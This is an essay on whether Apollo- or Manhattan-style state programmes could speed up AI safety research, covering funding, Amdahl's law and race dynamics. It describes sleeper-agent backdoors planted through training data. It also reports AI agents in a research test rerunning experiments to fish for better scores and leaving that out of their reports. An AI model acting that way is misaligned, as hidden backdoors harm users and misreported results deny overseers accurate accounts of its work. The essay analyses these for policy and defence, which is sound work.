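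Each later flight added something new, but not more than crews and controllers could learn in the time available. NASA also used robots to answer questions in advance. In June 1966 a Surveyor craft landed on the Moon and showed that the soil was firm enough to support a lander.

The first five crewed missions produced 116 recorded faults. Engineers dealt with each one before the next launch, and flights were usually about six weeks apart. On Apollo 10, a fuel cell's temperature began to fluctuate. Engineers from NASA and two contractors found the cause and a fix within weeks. Low thought the same problem might have taken a year or more as an ordinary research assignment.

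### The fire

The deadline that helped engineers solve problems quickly may also have contributed to the programme's worst failure. In January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died when their spacecraft caught fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. An exposed wire probably started the fire. It spread fast because the cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time.

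People inside the programme had seen signs of trouble. A contractor had warned the spacecraft manager, Joseph Shea, about the danger of fire, but nobody heeded the warning. In a 1965 report, Phillips had sharply criticised the work of North American, which built the command module and the rocket's second stage. Managers softened his message as they passed it up, and Webb had not known of the report.

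NASA investigated itself, and its team blamed both the agency and North American for careless engineering. The inquiry was mostly technical and did not settle how far the rush to the Moon had led to shortcuts. I think the deadline probably played some part. Replacing North American would have delayed the programme by months, which gave managers a reason to accept that its work had improved.

NASA changed the spacecraft and the people in charge of it. Engineers designed a new escape hatch, replaced flammable materials and altered the cabin atmosphere. Low took over from Shea. Webb forced North American to replace its space manager and hired Boeing to supervise how the contractors' parts fitted together. Astronauts did not fly again until October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

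NASA kept its deadline and continued to take risks to meet it. By August 1968 the lunar module was late, and there were signs that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon. Low proposed sending Apollo 8 into lunar orbit with the command module alone, and Webb was at first inclined to refuse. This time, though, NASA confirmed the plan only after a test, in which Apollo 7 flew the same type of spacecraft around the Earth for 11 days without a significant malfunction. Apollo 8 reached the Moon on Christmas Eve.

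### Guidance software

Apollo relied on software to steer, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than most other great engineering projects. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory received the guidance contract, Apollo's first major contract, 76 days after Kennedy asked Congress for the programme (Johnson and Giller, 1971, *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*).

Each craft had a computer with about 76 kilobytes of memory. Engineers wrote the program for a manoeuvre from the equations of motion, allowing for complications such as fuel sloshing in the tanks. Better Scientific Software's *Celebrating Apollo's 50th Anniversary* describes how they tested it, first in a simulation of the computer and spacecraft, then on a real computer with simulated equipment, and then with real sensors. Crews rehearsed with it in the spacecraft, and early flights tested it in space. A full program needed 1,000 to 1,200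 test runs, and testing took nearly 60 percent of the software budget.

About four months before launch, MIT froze the program and sent it to a manufacturer, which wove it into the computer's memory as a pattern of wires known as a rope. An engineer called a "rope mother" looked after all the code for one craft on one mission, from writing through testing, according to Hack the Moon (2019).

AI developers could copy the freeze by leaving a model unchanged between its final tests and its release. They could not copy most of the rest, because nobody writes a model's weights the way MIT's engineers wrote their code. The engineers wrote each instruction for a purpose, so they could trace a wrong result to the code that produced it.

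The engineers also knew the right answer, because the laws of motion determine where a spacecraft should be after its engine fires. When data from a flight did not match the simulation, they found that the simulation omitted part of the motion of the spacecraft's structure, and they corrected the simulation. No equation gives the right response to a request for medical advice, and training an AI model to improve one response can change others. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would also need about 13 million times the memory of an Apollo computer.

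MIT's Apollo software team grew to 350 engineers in 1968, but MIT still had trouble estimating how long programs would take. According to Better Scientific Software, one lesson of the effort was that more programmers do not mean faster development. Some parts of Apollo did not divide well among many teams, although the programme as a whole did.

### What Apollo did not need

NASA needed better rockets, computers and heat-resistant materials, but it did not need new basic physics. Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern ‘Moonshot’ Successful?* (2019) points out that the American engineer Robert Goddard had proposed liquid-fuelled rockets about 40 years before Kennedy set the goal. Money is less useful when the science is missing. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear weapons research from 1932, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak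 share, and still have had no bomb by 1935.

The government was Apollo's only customer, so the programme did not need a market. American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had a harder task, because it was supposed to make energy secure, clean and commercially viable at once, and private companies and households had to choose to use the results. The Congressional Research Service counts $118 billion of federal spending on this research over 35 years, compared with $98 billion for Apollo, both in 2008 dollars. Most observers consider the energy programmes less successful. Research on AI safety would face part of the same problem, since a new method would protect people only if developers adopted it.

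NASA could also succeed without controlling what the Soviet Union built. A failed Soviet Moon landing would not have hurt Americans, whereas a dangerous AI model built abroad could.

### Support for Apollo and its end

The historian Roger Launius reviewed opinion polls from the 1960s and found that most Americans usually did not think Apollo was worth its cost. Inside Science is therefore too generous in crediting the programme with "massive public support". Lambright argues that the consensus of 1961 was brief and gave NASA only a year or two to sign contracts and hire managers. After that, Webb had to work to maintain support. He persuaded Johnson, by then president, that Apollo belonged with his social programmes because it paid for university research and brought jobs to poorer regions. The two-person Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 also gave the public regular successes to watch while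 Apollo was still in development.

NASA's budget began to fall in 1966, and in the 1970s it was only about a third of its peak after inflation. President Nixon chose the space shuttle as a minimal way to keep astronauts flying. After six Moon landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had met its planned objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

A Moon landing remains an achievement after funding ends, but work on AI safety would have to continue for as long as developers kept releasing new models. A sudden surge of money is a poor way to fund such lasting work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* reports that surges in federal research budgets tend to fade, and that NASA now appears to have less money than steady growth would have given it. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, doubled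 between 1998 and 2003 and then stagnated. The share of successful grant applications fell from 30 percent to 12 percent, and many of the young scientists who had joined during the boom spent years in low-paid temporary posts.

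## Whether money and coordination would speed up AI safety research

For Apollo, NASA knew what it had to build, could divide the work among contractors and could tell when it had finished. Several Americans have proposed funding and directing AI safety research in a similar way. Their plans range from a $40-million-a-year fellowship to a national programme on the scale of Apollo, but few set a goal that anyone could check.

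### Five proposals

Samuel Hammond's May 2023 plan would give the government the most control. He wanted the government to compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture. Officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as the standards body NIST, would oversee the work. In the version published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the venture would write shared safety rules, build government data centres with no link to outside networks, and make the companies work together on alignment. The venture would also let academics study the insides of large models, and train models for government use.

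Hammond thought "several billion dollars" would be enough, less than the $24 billion the Manhattan Project cost in 2023 dollars. Some of it would pay for models much larger than companies could yet justify commercially. Researchers might deliberately train a few of these models to misbehave. They could then study dangerous failures years before such models became cheap enough to sell.

Hammond also proposed three tiers of control, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could keep selling products based on existing models. A developer of a somewhat more powerful model would have to disclose its plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres. Hammond preferred his project to licensing, but this last rule would in effect require a licence to train.

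Chessen and Martell proposed an Apollo-style programme in 2025 with seven aims, the fourth of which is safety and security research. The others are spreading AI through the economy, building useful civilian applications, exploring alternatives to today's main type of model, collecting national data, expanding the energy supply and avoiding a dangerous race with China. They want safety research partly to keep the public's trust. They note that nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet public fear greatly slowed its adoption. They give no budget. If the programme received Apollo's $100 billion a year, safety research would get about $14 billion from an equal split among the seven aims, but only $1 billion from a one percent share, so safety researchers would care less about the total than about how the government divided it.

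Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, wants a Manhattan Project for alignment alone. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he calls for a large increase in funding for many neglected approaches at once, but doesn't specify an amount or an agency to run the project. He also argues that the best alignment research makes models more capable. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to pay for that research.

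The Federation of American Scientists published a more modest plan, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). It lists three problems that companies are likely to neglect: predicting which abilities appear as models grow, protecting hardware and model weights from states, and preventing failures when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) interact. DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency) and the National Science Foundation would lead a consortium of companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return, they would get publicly funded researchers, early use of new security tools and the right to sell what the work produced.

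The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a new office under the Commerce and Defense departments, with fewer than 200 staff and about 80 percent of its spending going to outside organisations. It would start with one threat, the "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. An attacker might plant the trigger by tampering with the model's training data. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into the code it wrote, but only when a trigger was present, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Under the proposal, one group of teams would try to plant triggers in the leading companies' models, and another would build tools to find and prevent them.

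| Proposal | Cost | Goal | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Several billion dollars | Learn how very powerful models fail | Compulsory venture under a civilian agency |
| Chessen and Martell | None given; Apollo's scale as a comparison | Seven aims, one of them safety and security | Civilian federal programme |
| Rosenblatt | None given | Solve alignment through neglected approaches | None given |
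| Kraprayoon | $40 million a year for a fellowship and its grants; 5–10% of existing federal AI research money for the rest | Better testing, security and control of agents | Consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation |
| IFP | $250 million pilot, then several billion | Detect and prevent sleeper agents, then secure the whole development process | New office under two departments |

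Coordination would bring some of the benefit with little new money. IFP argues that skilled security researchers are too scarce for every AI company to develop the same tools separately, so sharing one set would free many of them for other work. Access to models is harder to arrange. Hammond would force companies to cooperate, whereas Kraprayoon would offer them something in return. A voluntary consortium will work well for problems that companies want solved, such as theft of their weights, but less well when outsiders want to study a fault that could delay a company's next release.

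### How far extra money can speed up research

Levin and Maas introduced the concept of "surface area" to work out when a government could build AGI by spending heavily, and did not apply it to safety. In their account, a problem has a small surface area when it needs a series of interdependent theoretical breakthroughs that only a few people can make, and a large one when researchers already have a list of well-defined sub-problems. They say a field is on the "runway" once that list is good enough for a huge engineering project to finish the job within a few years.

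A simple formula shows why this matters so much. Suppose a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and a programme can spread the rest over *N* times the usual resources. If the whole job would normally take one unit of time, the sequential part still takes *s*, and the rest now takes (1 − *s*)/*N*. So:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors.

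| Share done in sequence | 10 times the resources | 100 times the resources | Unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 times as fast | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With ten times the resources, a 20-year problem takes a little under 4 years if a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, but nearly 13 years if six tenths does. If the programme paid all its teams throughout, the first project would cost 1.9 times the original amount and the second 6.4 times.

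The table also suggests funding theory first. When *s* is 0.6, no amount of money can double the speed of the work. A theoretical advance that cut *s* to 0.3 would let the work go 2.7 times as fast with only ten times the resources. A few good theorists might therefore do more for a young field than a thousand engineers, and they would make the engineers more useful later.

The actual gains would be smaller, because the formula leaves out the effort of coordinating the teams. Apollo limited that effort by running so few wires between its spacecraft. The formula also assumes that the sequential share of the work is fixed and known, but researchers usually discover which tasks depend on others as they go.

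When nobody knows which approach will work, extra money can also help by funding many at once. If each project has an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem, ten projects have about a 10 percent chance that at least one will succeed, and 60 projects have about a 45 percent chance. This is the best argument for Rosenblatt's plan, but it holds only if the projects don't share a mistaken assumption, the sixtieth is about as good as the first, and somebody can recognise the one that has worked.

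### Four earlier programmes

Levin and Maas expected AGI to come within reach of a large engineering project at some point, because the same had happened with the atomic bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two big physics instruments. These examples are all successes. Levin and Maas mention one failure in a footnote, but a fair test of their reasoning would need to include more failures.

The Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars over 13 years, or $5.2 billion in all. Its goal was to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA, and it had essentially finished by 2003, though some difficult stretches took until 2022. Several centres could read different stretches at the same time and check their work by reading the same stretch again. The project spent money early on faster ways to read DNA, which amounted to lowering *s* before raising *N*. Mohsin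 notes that years of planning preceded its launch in 1990. The project continued after its first director resigned two years later.

The Human Brain Project spent about €100 million a year but did not find a comparable way to reach its goal. Researchers disagreed about how much detail a simulation needed and how to tell whether it was right. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter in 2014, and the project later put more of its effort into computing tools for brain research. It did produce significant advances in neuroscience.

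DARPA made a similar mistake with AI itself. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas say the agency wrongly believed it was on the runway. The money contributed to faster parallel computers and a driverless vehicle that could follow a road slowly, but nobody then had the methods or computing power to build AGI. The initiative's budget was about a quarter of the genome project's, before allowing for inflation, but it is hard to believe that four times as much money would have made it succeed.

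When President Nixon asked Congress for more money for cancer research in 1971, he compared the search for a cure to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon. The National Cancer Institute's budget then rose from about $230 million that year to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976. Instead, the age-adjusted US cancer death rate rose until 1991. By 2022 it had fallen by about a third from that peak, partly because fewer people smoked and partly because detection and treatment improved. Research from the 1970s into how genes cause cancer led to some of the new drugs, but only decades later.

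Cancer is many diseases, so nobody could have defined what would count as finishing the research. The money spent on it was probably still worthwhile, because the knowledge was useful whenever it arrived. An AI safety programme might have less time, since a method that takes 30 years to develop would be too late for the models that companies are training now.

### Safety work that money could buy now

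Some AI safety work, such as protecting weights from theft, already resembles the genome project. Companies know many of the necessary measures, such as limiting which staff can reach the weights, using chips that keep data encrypted while processing it, and watching for unusual traffic. Different teams can work on each measure, and hired attackers can test the result. Protection against the most capable states is less advanced, and Kraprayoon expects it to take several years of research. He suggests that the government promise to buy a secure data centre design once one exists, so that companies can invest in developing it without worrying that nobody will want it.

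A government can also pay for more tests. One group built AISI's Zero Energy network in five months. Ten such groups could not have built it in two weeks, but they could build ten different tests in five months. Tests need frequent replacement, so this would be a permanent expense.

Formal verification has the clearest goal. Engineers use it to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, for every possible input. A computer then checks the proof. ARIA, a British agency that funds risky, ambitious research, has a £59 million formal verification programme called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send signals over the internet that once travelled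 on dedicated wires, so a firewall with provably correct software would block some routes for an AI-assisted attack.

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. If engineers forget to forbid some kind of traffic, the firewall will let it through and the proof will still be valid. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that people will have to examine specifications with great care as AI produces more of the proofs. The method also works better for AI systems whose requirements can be defined precisely. Engineers can specify the voltage range a power grid must stay within and look for a proof that an AI controller will keep it there, but nobody has managed to define an honest answer as precisely.

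These kinds of work would reduce the damage from a badly aligned model without making it better aligned. They would therefore still be useful if alignment research took much longer than people hope, which is a good reason to fund them early.

### Alignment has no agreed finish line

IFP says there is no consensus on which directions in AI safety are most likely to lead to a solution. It points to a 2025 disagreement over interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In April, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an urgent effort to advance interpretability, hoping that it would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A month later, the head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind argued in an essay that it would not reliably find deceptive AI, though he still considered it useful alongside other methods. A programme director would have had to decide how much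 to spend on interpretability while two people who knew the field well disagreed about what it could achieve.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the work must happen in sequence. OpenAI measures a fault it finds in its current systems, tries a remedy and then tests the next model. If this is the right approach, a fairly large part of alignment research can already be done in parallel, because separate teams can work on each fault. A programme that gave many more researchers computing power and access to frontier models would then speed up the research a good deal.

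The founders of Resolution, a new research organisation whose staff include people from AISI's alignment team, put more weight on theory. They want principled reasons to expect a method to work, and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". An experiment shows how one model behaved in the situations researchers tested, while a sound theory might also cover a more capable model in untested situations. If progress depends on finding such a theory, most of the early work has to be done in sequence, so a large, sudden increase in funding would achieve little.

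A theory may describe an idealised system too unlike a real model to be useful, and a remedy that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that nobody knows which approaches will last as models improve, and gives this as a reason to fund outside work that does not share the company's assumptions.

The disagreement would also make it hard to declare success. Someone who repairs faults one by one might be satisfied if a model's failure rate kept falling, but a theorist would reply that the model may only have become better at recognising tests. Neither could point to an event as clear as the Apollo 11 crew's return to Earth.

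A narrower goal that anyone could check would help. IFP regards sleeper agents as a good representative of the wider problem, partly because no known method reliably detects or prevents them. A programme could plant hidden triggers in 100 models, mix these with 100 clean ones, and pay teams according to how many triggers they found and how few false alarms they raised. IFP would instead judge its pilot mainly on the quality of its analyses and exercises, which is much closer to measuring activity than results. Even a perfect score on the trigger test would not solve the wider problem, because a model that develops a bad goal during ordinary training may have no trigger to find.

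With ten times the resources, alignment research might go five times as fast or less than twice as fast, and nobody yet knows which. This uncertainty is a reason to fund many varied projects and expand the ones that turn a vague problem into tasks other teams can take on, rather than spend at Apollo's level from the first year.

### What governments spend today

Public spending on alignment is far below any of the larger proposals.

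| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million, or about $36 million, partly from companies and charities | 60 research projects |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million, or about $79 million, from 2024 to 2027 | Tools for mathematical proof, and their uses |
| CAISI (US) | At most $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Testing models |
| Genesis Mission (US) | $5 billion | AI for science |

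The Alignment Project had nearly doubled its original budget by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The government also promised a second round for that summer. But by August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Such interruptions make researchers reluctant to leave a secure job for a new field.

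A shortage of money may not have been the main limit on that first round. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. The 60 winners got an average of about £450,000 each, so funding the other 41 on the shortlist at the same rate would have cost about £18 million more, a trivial sum for a government. Funding all 800 would have cost about £360 million, but AISI had judged most of them less relevant, feasible or original. A programme of several billion dollars would soon run out of good applications unless it also trained people, which is the purpose of Kraprayoon's fellowship. The fellowship would cost $40 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its whole first round.

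Private funding has since overtaken the British fund. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single grant more than four times as large. Of that, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and the organisation's computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, so the grant has also moved some of the government's best researchers out of public service. A state programme would have to compete for the same few people, at least in its first years.

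ARIA's programme shows how public money can end up committed to work that companies would do anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's full budget as £59 million. ARIA had set aside £18 million of this to adapt AI models to use its mathematical tools. In late 2025, shortly before the application deadline, Dalrymple concluded that frontier models would soon gain most of the necessary skills by themselves, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The agency cancelled the competition and moved the money to the tools. It also gave up on a quick international agreement to release powerful AI only behind mathematically proven safeguards, and decided to focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

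This was good management, because a director saw that part of the plan had become pointless and his superiors let him stop it after a few conversations. But the episode also means that a ten-year plan for AI safety, with fixed contracts like Apollo's, could be out of date before its contractors had hired anyone.

The United States has no public alignment fund comparable to Britain's Alignment Project. IFP doubts that CAISI has the remit or resources for basic research into security. The Genesis Mission has more than a hundred times the Alignment Project's funding, but it exists to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Its size shows that Congress and the White House have the money to fund safety research on a larger scale.

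### Whether AI can do the research

If AI agents could do safety research, a programme could increase *N* by renting computers instead of training people for years. The Apollo Research proposal for grants of $100 million or more depends on this idea. OpenAI also gives it as one reason for building an automated researcher, though the same system could speed up work on more dangerous models.

Agents already do a lot of the work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the total labour would be 4.1 times as large. By the formula, research would then go 3.1 times as fast if a tenth of the work had to be done in sequence, but only 1.4 times as fast if six tenths did.

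A day of an agent's work is not yet worth that much. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. At 46 percent, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row only about 2 percent of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes. Success rates also vary widely around that average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder coding tasks needed to run models for users.

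OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to limit how fast the rest of the work can go. In August its agents did very little high-level planning. If agents made 80 percent of research ten times as fast and people did the rest at the current speed, research as a whole would go 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it at most five times as fast.

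AI could get around this limit by doing the sequential part faster. An agent works through the night and may need hours for a step that takes a person weeks. Suppose six tenths of the work is sequential and ten times the resources go into the rest. If agents do the sequential part three times as fast, the overall speed-up rises from 1.6 times to 4.2 times. For that, agents would have to choose promising questions and invent new methods, as well as write code to order.

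*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method ran slowly and, after an adjustment for this, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. It seems to have relied on older techniques. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it, so agents have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

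The test covered one problem, and models are improving quickly, so these scores may soon be out of date. The way the agents reported their work is more worrying for safety research. Both repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Human researchers had to go through all of the agents' work to find this.

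Adding more agents doesn't remove the need for this checking, which has to be done in sequence. If checking a result takes people a fifth as long as producing it would have, even a million agents can make research at most five times as fast.

Agents will therefore help most where a machine can check their work. In formal verification, a small, trusted program accepts or rejects each proof, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Much security work is similar, because a test can show whether an attack succeeds. Alignment results are harder to check. An agent might report that its new method makes a model more honest when the method has only taught the model to pass a test for honesty. A badly aligned agent may not be trying to find that fault. The hope in Resolution is that theory will help here too, by giving researchers a quicker way to tell which automated results deserve attention.

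As research is automated, grants also have to cover the use of AI. According to OpenAI's November figures, the median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, about as much as the Alignment Project's average grant for an entire project.

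## What a large state programme could make worse

A large programme founded for safety could put the public in more danger by helping developers build more capable models or by pushing a rival country to move faster. The seriousness of these dangers depends mostly on whether the programme only does research or also builds frontier models. The best-known precedent for a government building something dangerous is the Manhattan Project.

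### The Manhattan Project

Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, but officials responded slowly. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

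The army, which ran the Manhattan Project, told most workers only what they needed to know for their jobs. Nearly all members of Congress voted on the money without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then Soviet spies had sent home details of the work. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite the leak as evidence that no AI project could be perfectly secure either.

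By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working, though Joseph Rotblat had left once the German threat was gone. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff worked hardest to finish quickly after the surrender. Officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, so the purpose changed more for the scientists than for the people directing them.

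Some scientists objected. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The Interim Committee, which advised the president, consulted a panel of four physicists, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the physicists were not full members and could not bind the committee. The panel reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition to Truman, who probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

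Historians still disagree about whether a demonstration would have worked. But the dissenters had no vote and could not appeal to Congress or the public without revealing the secret.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to teach it goals that nobody could write down precisely. By 2022 OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. The method made models easier to direct but also much easier to sell, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success.

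Whether such research reduces risk depends on how much it speeds up each kind of progress. Suppose developers will have a dangerous model in 8 years, and researchers need 10 years to learn how to control it:

| Effect of the programme | Dangerous model arrives | Control method arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years too late |
| Safety work twice as fast | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years early |
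| Safety work twice as fast, capability work 1.5 times as fast | 5.3 years | 5 years | 4 months early |
| Safety work 1.25 times as fast, capability work 1.5 times as fast | 5.3 years | 8 years | 2.7 years too late |

If the programme makes safety work *a* times as fast and capability work *b* times as fast, control comes first only when 10/*a* is less than 8/*b*. So *a* has to be more than 1.25 times *b*.

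Teaching models to follow complicated instructions makes them much more capable, while protecting weights from theft has almost no effect on capability. Automated research could speed up both kinds of work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a hard limit on how much AI agents may speed up research, because a 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

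Companies already spend so much on capability that a modest public programme would probably add little to it. This is somewhat uncertain, because the 2017 method's influence came from a good idea rather than a large budget.

### Proposals and forecasts of a race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a race to AGI in the first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members approved the report. Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others.

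The recommendation came with no safety conditions. When Axios (2025) asked about losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That is a reason to prefer American AGI only if somebody can control it. A year later, the commission's top recommendation was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

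Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is mainly a forecast, though he also calls a government project the only sane option. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as a model hacking critical systems, to alarm officials in Washington by 2026 or 2027. The leading companies would then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those between the Defense Department and Boeing. By 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and by 2030 they would have built superintelligence, AI much smarter than people.

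His three main reasons were that no company could keep out Chinese spies by itself, that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period. By December 2026 models had indeed broken into real organisations' systems, and the government had begun to intervene. But it had chosen a voluntary accord with six companies rather than a merger, though the forecast still has two years left.

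### How a rival might respond

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would try to stop the commission's project, because the United States might use superintelligence to dominate China or might lose control of it. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite and easy to attack. Chinese agents could start with cyberattacks that secretly spoil training runs. If those failed, China could bomb the data centres.

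"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. It recommends that governments keep the stand-off stable by building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see into them and stating clearly what would provoke an attack.

A rival that fears superintelligence has a reason to sabotage private companies too, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say several of these companies are already running "AI Manhattan Projects". A state project would provoke rivals more because the government would have announced that it wanted supremacy. The project would also put more of the work in one place, where a rival could attack it.

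Sabotage might not work, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage would probably fail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that sabotage requires each side to be able to see and reach the other's projects. Security would have to be tight enough to keep a model from terrorists but loose enough to let rival governments in. These are good reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, but they offer less reassurance about a state project, because a frightened government that cannot sabotage it quietly may race harder or attack openly.

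Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a country should hold back if *q* is above 1/9.

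That low threshold depends on assuming that winning is worth little, because the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold for *q* would rise to 1/2. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice, which is roughly what supporters of a race believe. But even they should expect a publicly announced race to lower the other side's estimate of *q*.

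Rivalry also changes how much danger officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and they fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate 10 percent or more. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If the government considers defeat by China as bad as human extinction, it goes ahead.

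Estimates of rivals' progress can be wrong. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution largely on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress.

### Secrecy and outside criticism

A state project would have good reason to hide its model weights, but officials might also hide its test results and accidents. Companies have learned from each other's failures. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in, Anthropic searched its own records as a result and found three. If both had been working inside a classified programme, outside researchers would not have heard of any of these break-ins, and other teams in the same programme might not have either.

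Secrecy might not protect the project from foreign governments. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which rivals keep pace if their spies can get in and may attack if their spies are kept out. Chessen and Martell, who prefer Apollo's openness, add that the main techniques have been spreading around the world since 2017. They conclude that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret would probably fail and would slow American researchers.

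### Backing the wrong approach

The Manhattan Project handled technical uncertainty well. It tried several ways to enrich uranium and also made plutonium. When tests in 1944 showed that the first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, Los Alamos reorganised around another. The project's directors could adapt because they could tell how much usable uranium each process produced and whether a design was likely to explode.

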